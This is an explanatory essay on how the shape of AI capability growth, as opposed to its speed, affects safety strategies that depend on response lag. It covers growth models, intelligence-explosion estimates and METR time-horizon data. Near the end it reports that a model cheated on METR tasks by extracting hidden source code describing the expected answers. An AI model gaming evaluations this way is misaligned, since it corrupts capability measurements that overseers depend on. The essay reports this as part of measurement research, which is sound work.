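# Which AI safety strategies depend on the shape of capability growth rather than its speed

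## What is the shape of a growth curve, and how does it differ from its speed?

AI safety strategies are plans for keeping advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of it. Developers carry out some of these plans, such as testing systems before release, and governments carry out others, such as setting rules on computing power or making agreements with rival countries. Nearly all of them take time to work because someone has to notice a danger, find a remedy and put it in place, while AI systems keep improving.

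The problem has become more pressing because AI systems now do part of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the resulting feedback could compress years of advances into months and outpace normal policymaking. Most discussion of that prospect is about speed, which determines how soon a protection must be in place. But the shape of the curve, meaning how the growth rate changes over time, determines whether a response time that is good enough this year will still be good enough in three years.

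### Speed stretches or squeezes time

A(t) is the capability of the best AI system at time t. Researchers disagree about what A should measure, and some of what follows depends on that choice, but for now we treat A as a number that increases over time.

If A(t) is the original capability curve, running the same history ten times as fast gives A(10t). Every level of capability arrives in the same order, in a tenth of the time. Ord (2026) uses this case in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If AI assistance had this effect, the world would get a decade of human-only progress each year, along with many of the dangers, but the curve would keep its fundamental shape. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a similar case, a hundred years of technological development in ten, and argues that human decision-making would struggle to keep up. Real speed-ups would be less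 uniform, and the same paper expects mathematics and computer science to gain more than particle physics or drug development, where progress depends on slow experiments.

A speed-up is also different from an early start. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord defines a speed-up as compressing a curve horizontally by a constant factor, and an advancement as shifting the whole curve earlier. His curve tracks how well humanity fares over time, not AI capability. A forecast that moves a milestone two years earlier could reflect a speed-up or an advancement.

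The shape of a growth curve is what stays the same when the whole curve is sped up by a constant factor. Suppose a system's capability doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3. At ten times the speed, the doublings take 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3 months, but each still takes half as long as the one before it.

The same split shows up in the equation that economists commonly use for such feedback, which Ord takes as a starting point:

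dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the rate at which capability rises. In this family of curves, k sets the speed, so doubling k halves the time capability takes to get from one level to another. The exponent r sets the shape by determining how strongly existing capability feeds further growth. Integrating the equation shows that each doubling of capability takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the previous one, which is about 1.41 times as long when r is ½, equally long when r is 1, and half as long when r is 2.

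Many small speed-ups can add up to a change in a curve's shape. Ord starts with a straight line and adds a 1% speed-up in every period, so the slope compounds and the line becomes an exponential. If each speed-up also hastened the later ones, the curve would go to infinity at a finite date.

### The shapes

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) classifies growth by how the growth rate changes as the level rises, with outside inputs such as human labour held constant. This depends on an elasticity, the percentage by which the pace of improvement increases when the level rises by 1%. The growth rate falls if the elasticity is below one, stays the same if it equals one, and rises if it is above one. In the power-law equation, the elasticity is r. It also matters for safety whether accelerating growth reaches infinity at a finite date and whether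 there is a ceiling.

| Shape | An example | Successive doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-exponential | A = (1 + ct)^2 | Each takes longer, without end |
| Exponential | A = 2^(t/D) | Each takes the same time D |
| Super-exponential, never infinite | A = 2^(e^(ct)) | Each takes less time, but the total has no limit |
| Singular | A = T/(T − t) | Each takes less time, and all of them fit before date T |
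| Bounded (logistic) | A = K/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−kt)) | Each takes longer, and they stop at the ceiling K |
| Jump | No formula | Several arrive in one step |

Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date, though people often treat the two as the same. They coincide in the power-law equation, where every r above 1 gives a hyperbola or something close to it, but Ord shows that this comes from the choice of equation. If dA/dt equals A log(A), growth is doubly exponential, which outruns every exponential but never reaches infinity. The same is true of growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, where A rises as e^(0.05t²). For growth to be singular, the doubling times have to shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite total. Ray Solomonoff described the classic example in 1985. Computers that do their own research double their speed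 in two years, then in one, then in six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings take four years in total.

Ord thinks singular growth is hard to achieve because the generation time, the time an AI system takes to help produce its improved successor, would have to shrink towards zero. Modellers generally don't expect anything to become infinite; they expect the equation to stop fitting before the date at which it reaches infinity. The infinity is therefore best read as a sign that some limit the equation leaves out will end the growth. Nobody chose that limit, and it may be very high.

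Bounded growth is hard to recognise early because a logistic curve far below its ceiling looks like an exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) describes a version of this for AI, in which several S-shaped curves multiply together. Their product grows exponentially until the first curve starts to level off, and it flattens after the last one has. Growth can also change shape over time. Ord finds it plausible that AI would move from today's exponential through a period of acceleration to a much steeper exponential, and then level off.

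AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks) defines a discontinuity, or jump, as an advance that pushes some measure well above what past progress would predict. Its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Computer chess had a jump of a bit over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in any technology, and AI Impacts had verified around five. By this definition, a self-improving AI would not be a jump, however quickly it improved, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. The two might look similar from outside, but only acceleration produces intermediate systems, even if they last just weeks.

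### The response-lag test

Let L be the response lag, the time from a sign of danger to a protection that works. The sign appears at time t, when capability is A(t). By the time the protection works, capability has reached A(t + L). The ratio of the two,

A(t + L) / A(t),

is the overshoot: how many times more capable the systems are than the one that gave the warning. Neither Ord nor Cunningham and colleagues set out a test of this kind, but their formulas yield the answers with a little algebra.

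If capability grows exponentially with doubling time D, the overshoot is 2^(L/D). This is the same at every date, so a regulator who copes once copes every time. If capability grows as a power of time, t^p, the overshoot is (1 + L/t)^p, which falls towards 1 as t increases. The overshoot also falls towards 1 as capability nears a ceiling. In both of these cases, old institutions gradually become fast enough without changing.

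For the hyperbola A = T/(T − t), the overshoot is (T − t)/(T − t − L). It rises as the date T approaches and becomes infinite when the remaining time equals L. This happens for any fixed lag, however short, because the remaining time eventually shrinks to L. If growth accelerates but never becomes infinite, the overshoot still keeps rising but stays finite. On the curve e^(0.05t²), with t in months, a one-month lag produces an overshoot factor of 1.05 at the start, 2.9 after ten months and 7.8 after twenty.

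When capability jumps, the length of the lag hardly matters. If the sign comes the day before an eightfold jump, a lag of two days and a lag of two months both leave protection at least eight times too low, so adequate protection has to exist before the sign appears.

Running a curve c times as fast has the same effect on the overshoot as keeping the curve and making the lag c times as long. On an exponential, dividing the lag by c then returns the overshoot to its original value permanently. Exponentials are still a concern if the lag does not shrink to match. With a twelve-month doubling time and a nine-month lag, the overshoot is 1.7. If the curve runs ten times as fast and the lag stays at nine months, the overshoot is 181.

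The test rests on two disputable assumptions. One is that ratios matter, so that going from 1 to 2 is as hard to deal with as going from 100 to 200. If absolute differences matter instead, a fixed lag fails on an exponential too, since the gap A(t + L) − A(t) keeps widening. The conclusion about the hyperbola depends less on the choice of scale. Ord points out that a quantity that becomes infinite at some date still does so if one measures its logarithm, whereas exponential growth on one scale can be linear on another.

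The other assumption is that the lag stays fixed, but AI might speed up the response as well as the danger. Chan and colleagues think this could happen in cybersecurity, where attack and defence are both largely digital. They are less hopeful about biology, because AI may help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. On a hyperbola, the lag would have to keep shrinking in proportion to the time left, and the delays in factories and legislatures do not shrink like that. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing in advance, which here means starting the response before the sign appears.

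### Four curves with the same first year

The four curves below illustrate the difference and are not forecasts. They all start at 1 and reach 2 after twelve months.

| Curve (t in months) | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola, 24/(24 − t) | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Exponential, 2^(t/12) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Logistic with ceiling 16 | 12 | 13 | 17 | never |
| Quadratic, (1 + 0.0345t)^2 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 |

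The hyperbola follows Solomonoff's pattern, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, but at twice the speed, so it reaches infinity after 24 months instead of four years. For most of the first year, an observer would have trouble telling the curves apart. At month 6, they are all between 1.33 and 1.46, and the hyperbola is the lowest. By month 21, the hyperbola has reached 8 and the others are between 3.0 and 3.4.

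Now give society a response lag of nine months. The overshoot depends on how capable AI is when the sign of danger appears:

| Curve | Sign at level 1 | Sign at level 2 | Sign at level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola | 1.60 | 4.00 | infinite |
| Exponential | 1.68 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| Logistic | 1.69 | 1.62 | 1.48 |
| Quadratic | 1.72 | 1.49 | 1.33 |

In the first column, the hyperbola looks the safest of the four curves. A government that checked its nine-month procedure at the start would find that it worked slightly better under hyperbolic growth than under the other three.

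Whether a nine-month lag is too long depends on how much further growth in capability the protection can withstand. If it holds against systems up to twice as capable as the one that prompted it, the lag has to be shorter than the time capability takes to double again. On the exponential, the logistic and the quadratic, a nine-month lag is short enough at every date. On the hyperbola, it is too long for any sign that appears after month 6, when capability has risen by only a third. For signs that appear after month 15, when capability has reached 2.67, the equation has capability passing every finite level before the protection arrives. A protection that holds up to a factor of ten fails for signs that appear after month 14, only eight months later than one that holds up to a factor of two.

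Faster institutions eventually fail too. With the twofold margin, cutting the lag from nine months to three moves the point of failure from month 6 to month 18, and a one-month lag moves it to month 22. By contrast, if an exponential suddenly starts doubling every four months instead of every twelve, the nine-month lag produces an overshoot of 4.8 instead of 1.68. That is a serious failure, but a single reform that cuts the lag to three months brings the overshoot back to 1.68 and keeps it there.

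### What "fast" and "slow" takeoff left unclear

Writers on AI have long used "takeoff" to mean the transition from AI with little influence to AI with overwhelming influence, and have argued over whether it would be fast or slow. They used "fast" and "slow" to answer three separate questions: how long the transition lasts, whether intermediate systems appear along the way, and whether growth keeps accelerating.

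Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) classifies takeoffs by duration. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) lists his categories: decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition based on how abruptly growth accelerates instead of how long takeoff lasts. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before the first year in which it doubles, and completes a doubling over eight years before it first doubles in two. AI Impacts found that anything other than a slow takeoff by this standard would be nearly unprecedented. The only apparent exceptions in the historical estimates of world output fall between 10,000 and 3,000 BC.

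Christiano's limit is loose. If it is applied to capability instead of output, the hyperbola above counts as a slow takeoff at every scale. For example, its twelve-month doubling ends at month 12, and its first three-month doubling begins at month 18. Within the power-law family, only curves with r above 3 are abrupt enough to exceed the limit. A takeoff can therefore count as "slow" even when no fixed response time is good enough.

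*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* describes how the debate later moved to the words "continuous" and "discontinuous". Takeoff is continuous if capability stays roughly where an extrapolation of past progress would have put it, and discontinuous if it jumps well above that. Christiano expected merely very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI, probably by years, but the essay notes that progress could still count as continuous if the gap were shorter. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares fast but continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every millimetre but very steep. It discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them in about three years.

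The old terms are still in use. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that "slow" has come to mean "smooth", even though a smooth takeoff may well be over sooner because AI starts contributing to AI research earlier. Policymakers who hear "slow" will think they have more time. Measuring output also causes confusion. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* explains that AI could improve gradually for years while making up a small part of the economy, and then appear in the output figures all at once.

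"Intelligence explosion" also has two meanings. Chan and colleagues use it for an AI-driven acceleration that squeezes years of advances into months or less, a definition mostly about speed. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capability reaching infinity in finite time, which depends only on the curve's shape. A very steep exponential could meet the first definition but not the second.

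### The strategies

Current safety and governance proposals each involve a lag, such as the time it takes to run a test or negotiate a treaty.

- Iterative deployment means releasing successively stronger systems so that developers and society learn from each; *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out one case for it, on the ground that time during takeoff is worth more than time before.
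- Reliance on warning shots means counting on a limited, visible failure to reveal a larger danger while there is still time to act.
- An evaluation gate lets development or release go ahead only after a system has passed specified tests or its developer has put safeguards in place.
- Limits on computing power use the chips and data centres that AI depends on as the point of control.
- Pacing means deliberately delaying the date at which AI of a given capability is developed, for instance through a cap on how far capability may rise within a set period, one of the options that Chan and colleagues list.
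- An agreed pause commits rival countries to stop or slow together, and needs some way for each to check on the others.
- Accelerated safety research tries to make the understanding of AI systems grow as quickly as their capability, increasingly with AI doing the work.
- Adaptation leaves the curve alone and strengthens what surrounds it, from medical countermeasures and emergency plans to legal limits on how governments use AI.

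## What would make AI progress accelerate, hold steady or level off?

The shape of AI progress determines whether the lag in any of these strategies stays short enough, and that shape depends largely on how much AI systems help to build better ones. They can help with hardware, by designing better chips, or with software, meaning the algorithms, training data and methods that get more out of existing chips. Software improvements can be used in further research almost immediately, whereas better chips must first be manufactured. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on software, as do most of the models below.

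In the feedback loop, better AI systems do more of the research, which amounts to hiring more and faster researchers, and this larger workforce then produces still better systems. Engineers have long used computers to design faster computers, but AI may be able to take over a larger share of the work. Anthropic, a leading AI company, reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at running costs like today's, one such company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

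A workforce that size would speed up research, but progress would keep accelerating only if the workforce grew faster than the research got harder.

### Where the exponent comes from

In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, the exponent r measures the net effect of existing capability, A, on further progress. Growth is exponential if r is 1, slower than exponential if r is below 1, and singular if r is above 1, meaning that capability would become infinite in a finite time. If r is 0, existing capability has no effect on progress and growth is linear. If r is negative, growth is slower than linear. Economists call the exponential case a knife edge because even a slight change in r eventually produces a different kind of curve.

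To find out what r might be, modellers borrow from a theory of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord sets out the central equation:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures crowding. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by only about 52%, because they duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.25 and the workforce stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 16%.

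With a constant number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth is sub-exponential. Jones's explanation for the steady exponential growth of the past is that the population kept growing exponentially too. AI changes this because the researchers are themselves a product of the research. Suppose AI does all the work, and let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If C is the computing power devoted to research, the workforce is L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

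dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays constant, everything in front of A is a constant and plays the part of k, and the exponent is

r = 1 + λ − β

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, meaning the extra researchers add more than the growing difficulty takes away. It stays exponential if the two are equal, and slows down if β is greater. A one-off doubling of C speeds everything up by a factor of 2^λ but does not affect r.

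Strictly speaking, this describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, since A measures efficiency rather than intelligence. Ord thinks it may be a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### A second quantity called r

Forethought, a research organisation that has published several of the main estimates, also uses r, but uses it for the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. "Returns ratio" is a clearer name for this. If research effort grows at a steady rate in Jones's model, software growth settles at the rate where the growing workforce exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. The ratio of software growth to effort growth is then λ/β.

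This ratio exceeds 1 exactly when 1 + λ − β does, so both versions of r have the same threshold. Away from the threshold, their values differ a good deal. Forethought's later model also accounts for the computing power that experiments need, and gives labour a weight α of 0.5. Its median values are λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, so the returns ratio is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1.2, while the exponent is 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 1.05. With these values, a returns ratio of 1.2 makes each doubling only about 3% shorter than the last, whereas an exponent of 1.2 would make it 13% shorter.

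### Would software progress accelerate?

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a toy example to show that progress can either slow or accelerate as ideas get harder to find. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can now run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after takes eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

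Eth and Davidson draw on Epoch AI's estimates of the returns ratio. The central estimate is 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, though the last two are less like modern AI. Eth and Davidson raise their guess to between 1 and 4 to allow for kinds of progress that the efficiency figures leave out. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers achieved all the past gains while their computing power was growing, and that growth may explain some of the gains. They put the chance of an accelerating software explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that hardware stays fixed after AI has taken over the research and that nobody steps in to stop the explosion.

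Progress could be hard to handle even if it slows down. If the first doubling takes a month and the returns ratio is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software improves about thirtyfold in the first year. Eth and Davidson consider that roughly comparable to the recent pace of AI progress from all sources, but it would happen when AI could already do the work of its own developers.

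Chan and colleagues cite more recent estimates that put the returns ratio between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If the ratio stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. AI does not seem to have reached the point where progress accelerates by itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require each one-point rise on an index of AI capability to make research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the current effect at 9% and think it is rising.

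### How far would it go?

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, try to estimate the size of the explosion. Their scenario begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Computing power then stays constant. Three quantities drive the results:

- The initial speed-up is how much faster software progress becomes at the start. They use a range from 2 to 32, with a median of 8, partly on the basis of a survey of five researchers.
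- The returns ratio ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The distance to the ceiling ranges from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in the efficiency of training. Each is worth about a year of AI progress at the recent rate.

The initial speed-up sets the speed of the explosion, so doubling it makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast. The returns ratio sets the shape, and the distance to the ceiling determines how long that shape can last. Davidson and Houlden used a short program to simulate repeated doublings of the software. After each doubling, the program calculates how long the next will take and lowers the returns ratio slightly, so that the ratio reaches zero at the ceiling. They ran it many times with values drawn at random from their ranges.

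In about 60% of the runs, more than three years of AI progress took place within one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years did. A year of progress here means total progress at the recent rate. Half of that progress came from extra computing power, so software has to make up for the missing half. Davidson and Houlden don't trust the exact figures, but they think progress over a year could easily be three times as fast as it has been and might be ten times as fast. They don't expect it to be thirty times as fast without a major new approach to AI.

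Converting their returns ratios into the exponent of the growth equation shows how much these curves bend at the start:

| Returns ratio | Exponent r | Each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (low end) | 0.55 | 37% longer |
| 1.2 (median) | 1.05 | 3% shorter |
| 3.6 (high end) | 1.22 | 14% shorter |

The conversion uses their median figure for crowding. With all inputs at their medians, the returns ratio falls below 1 once software has completed a sixth of the doublings between its starting point and the ceiling. Their formula implies that the pace of progress has by then risen by less than a third on top of the initial eightfold speed-up. The median case is therefore mostly a change of speed. Shape matters much more in the runs where the returns ratio is high and the ceiling is far away.

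Critics have objected that the model is much more elaborate than its evidence supports. Its estimate of the distance to the ceiling includes a guess that AI could improve on the human brain's basic learning algorithm by a factor of 3 to 30, and they said nothing in the paper rules out 300 or three million. They also worried that casual readers might think a formal simulation had narrowed down the answer when most of its inputs were guesses. Davidson replied that the simulation is only four lines long, that the paper is long because it estimates each input in several ways, and that stating the assumptions precisely lets other people change them. But Davidson agreed that the ceiling was especially speculative, and tested a range whose top was six orders of magnitude higher. The chance of making three years of progress in one year barely changed, while the chance of making ten years of progress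 in one year rose by about ten percentage points.

The objection therefore weakens the ten-year figure more than the three-year one. An eightfold speed-up in software that stayed constant for a year would deliver four years of progress. Ten years of progress usually requires the acceleration to continue, which depends on the returns ratio and the ceiling. The evidence about the ceiling is the weakest in the model.

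### Why the length of each round matters

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds. Developers, human or AI, have to design a new system, train it and put it to work before it can speed up the next round. Ord compares this to microphone feedback, which gets louder in steps, one for each trip the sound makes around the loop between microphone and speaker. At a distance of 30 metres, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, so a smooth curve describes the feedback well enough, but a round of AI improvement can take months or years.

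Let A_n be capability after n rounds, and let f(A) be the gain that a system of capability A makes in one round:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

Each round adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite after any finite number of rounds, however quickly f grows. If f(A) is A², for example, the smooth equation gives a hyperbola that reaches infinity in finite time. The version with rounds gives 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and so on, which grows faster than any exponential but stays finite.

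Capability can therefore reach infinity by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds happen before then, which requires the generation times to add up to a finite total. The total is infinite if rounds have any minimum length, such as three months. Even generation times that shrink towards zero may shrink too slowly. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, … months add up to an infinite total, whereas rounds of ½, ¼, ⅛, … months add up to one month. Ord calls the requirement of a finite total the Zeno condition. He proves that growth is singular if and only if it meets this condition and capability rises without bound.

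Bigger gains cannot make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. Ord gives the example of a process that multiplies A by 2^A in every round, with the nth round taking 1/n units of time. This process never becomes singular. But a process that adds only 1/n in the nth round does become singular if that round takes 1/n^1.01 units of time. Doubling times can be misleading because they may fall to zero even when every round takes the same time, as long as each round brings a large enough gain. That growth would be super-exponential but not singular.

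Ord finds the same thing in a smooth equation with a delay, dA/dt = f(A(t − T)), where the rate of progress depends on AI's capability a time T earlier. If T is fixed, growth can be super-exponential but cannot become infinite in finite time. This holds whatever causes the delay, so a rule that imposed one would have the same effect.

The length of each round of improvement depends partly on training time. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading system can take three months or more, but Eth and Davidson point out that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into 20 months. Ord doubts that the rounds could keep getting shorter indefinitely. Some improvements, such as a new way of printing chips, take decades, and better methods for the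 main stage of training take months. AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes a system good at research, and the gains from redesigning them would soon run out.

He concludes that super-exponential growth without a singularity is the more likely of the two, because it only requires the gain per round to grow proportionally faster than capability.

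If society takes a fixed time to respond to a sign of danger, capability can still grow far beyond the level at which the sign appeared. Suppose capability follows the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, with each step taking three months, and society takes nine months to respond. If the sign appears at level 1, capability is 42 times higher by the time the protection works. The multiple is 903 for a sign at level 2 and more than 500,000 for a sign at level 6.

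### What could slow it down

A minimum generation time limits how quickly capability can grow, but not how high it can go. Once rounds cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential if each round multiplies capability by the same factor, and linear if each round adds the same amount. Ord represents a ceiling by subtracting a second term from the growth equation, one that is negligible at first and eventually cancels out all further growth. He lists several places where the ceiling might be:

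- Intelligence itself may have limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, and some chaotic systems would remain unpredictable.
- Resources are finite. The solar system has one star, and reaching the others would take a very long time.
- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best algorithm that could run on the same chips.
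- Training data may leave out a lot of what a system needs to know, especially knowledge that people can't put into words.
- The first self-improving system may have limitations that halt its progress before it gets to any of these levels.

These ceilings could be at very different heights, so two intelligence explosions could end at different levels. To estimate how far away the ceiling is, Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs while a person grows up and learns. That suggests room for about four orders of magnitude of improvement to reach human efficiency, and they guess that there are another four to ten beyond it. Even the low end of their overall range, six orders of magnitude, allows about 20 more doublings. A ceiling that far away would do little to help an institution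 that can only cope with one or two doublings at a time.

Progress can also stall well below any general ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until another part limits progress. Suppose that training a system involves two processes that cost 50 units each. If AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls from 100 to about 50 and stays there until AI improves the other. A shortage of human judgement, data or computing power for experiments could have a similar effect. Chan and colleagues regard it as an open question whether experiments would limit progress in this way. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion.

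Progress might stall in only some abilities. In another of Cunningham and colleagues' models, AI keeps getting better at tasks whose answers are quick to check, such as making code more efficient, but its broader usefulness does not accelerate. Defences against cyberattack might then have to keep up with a differently shaped growth in AI capabilities than defences against biological weapons.

Money could instead help progress accelerate, because better AI earns more, and the income pays for more chips and data, which improve AI further. In Cunningham and colleagues' equations, this loop adds to the software loop, so the two together could pass the threshold for acceleration even if software alone did not. They expect the money loop to work more slowly than the software loop.

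### Four phases

The minimum generation time and the ceiling together explain the sequence of shapes that Ord finds plausible. The last column below applies the response-lag test to that sequence, which Ord does not do.

| Phase | What drives it | Shape | Overshoot for a fixed lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human research | Exponential | Constant |
| 1 | AI takes over research and shortens each round | Super-exponential | Rising |
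| 2 | Rounds have reached their minimum length | Much steeper exponential | Constant, but far higher |
| 3 | Capability approaches its ceiling | Levelling off | Falling towards 1 |

On this account, the period in which any fixed response time eventually becomes too long is temporary. An institution that got through phase 1 could catch up in phase 2 with a single reform, if that reform cut its response time by as much as AI had cut the doubling time. But it would first have to cope with phase 1 without knowing how steep the next exponential would be.

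Ord also warns that making singular growth less likely does not make self-improving AI safe. Even the tenfold speed-up he describes, which leaves the shape of today's curve unchanged, could be dangerously fast.

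## Can measurements tell which curve AI is on?

A government that knew which phase AI progress was in could choose strategies that suit it. The best-known evidence about the current phase comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

### The time horizon

METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it. Scores on ordinary tests stop at 100%, so they cannot show whether capability is growing exponentially, whereas a time horizon has no upper limit.

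METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the average of their successful times as the length of the task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

p = σ(β(log h − log x))

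Here x is the length of the task, p is the agent's chance of completing it, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. h is the horizon, the task length at which that chance is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The horizon doesn't show that AI can do any two-hour job, because the tasks are self-contained, a computer can score them, and the people who set the times know as little about the project as a new recruit would.

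In the original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The doubling times, in days, depend on both the tasks and the starting year:

| Models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
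| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 (with original estimates before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Most of the difference between the two columns comes from the change in tasks. On the new set, the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the line between them became steeper even though neither model had changed.

The doubling time is still more reliable than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, because the recorded times for those tasks would be too short. This possible bias remains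 untested.

### Off the end of the ruler

METR's test suite has too few long tasks to measure the latest models reliably. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June, METR (2026) ran a later model, Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. The results were consistent with progress staying roughly on trend.

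Cheating makes a model's time horizon even harder to measure. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. The gap between the lowest and highest figures equals about a year and a half of growth at a four-month doubling time. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

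METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks and reported that these capabilities are becoming more difficult to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But models did worse where the work needed judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

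### Three curves through the same points

METR's exponential is a straight line through the logarithm of the horizon, plotted against release date. For models released up to March 2025, it fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. This is limited evidence against acceleration, because most of the fast growth came later. The doubling times in the table get shorter as the starting year gets later. Super-exponential growth would produce this pattern, but so would a single increase in speed around 2024, for example if developers got a lasting boost from reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts.

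Forecasts from the long-run trend have turned out too low. At the start of 2026, the leading measured model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. In the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher writes that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and that they had guessed 24. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. Starting from METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, a 196-day doubling time would have given 7 hours by then, and an 89-day doubling time would have given 9.6 hours. The faster exponential came closer, though the uncertainty range for Opus 4.5 alone was just under 3 to 12 hours.

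*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI reaches superhuman ability, based on extrapolated trends, war games and expert feedback. Its chart of coding ability included a super-exponential line for the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. In *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) reported that GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes by this standard in August 2025. Another participant pointed out that the line reached four hours by the end of that year.

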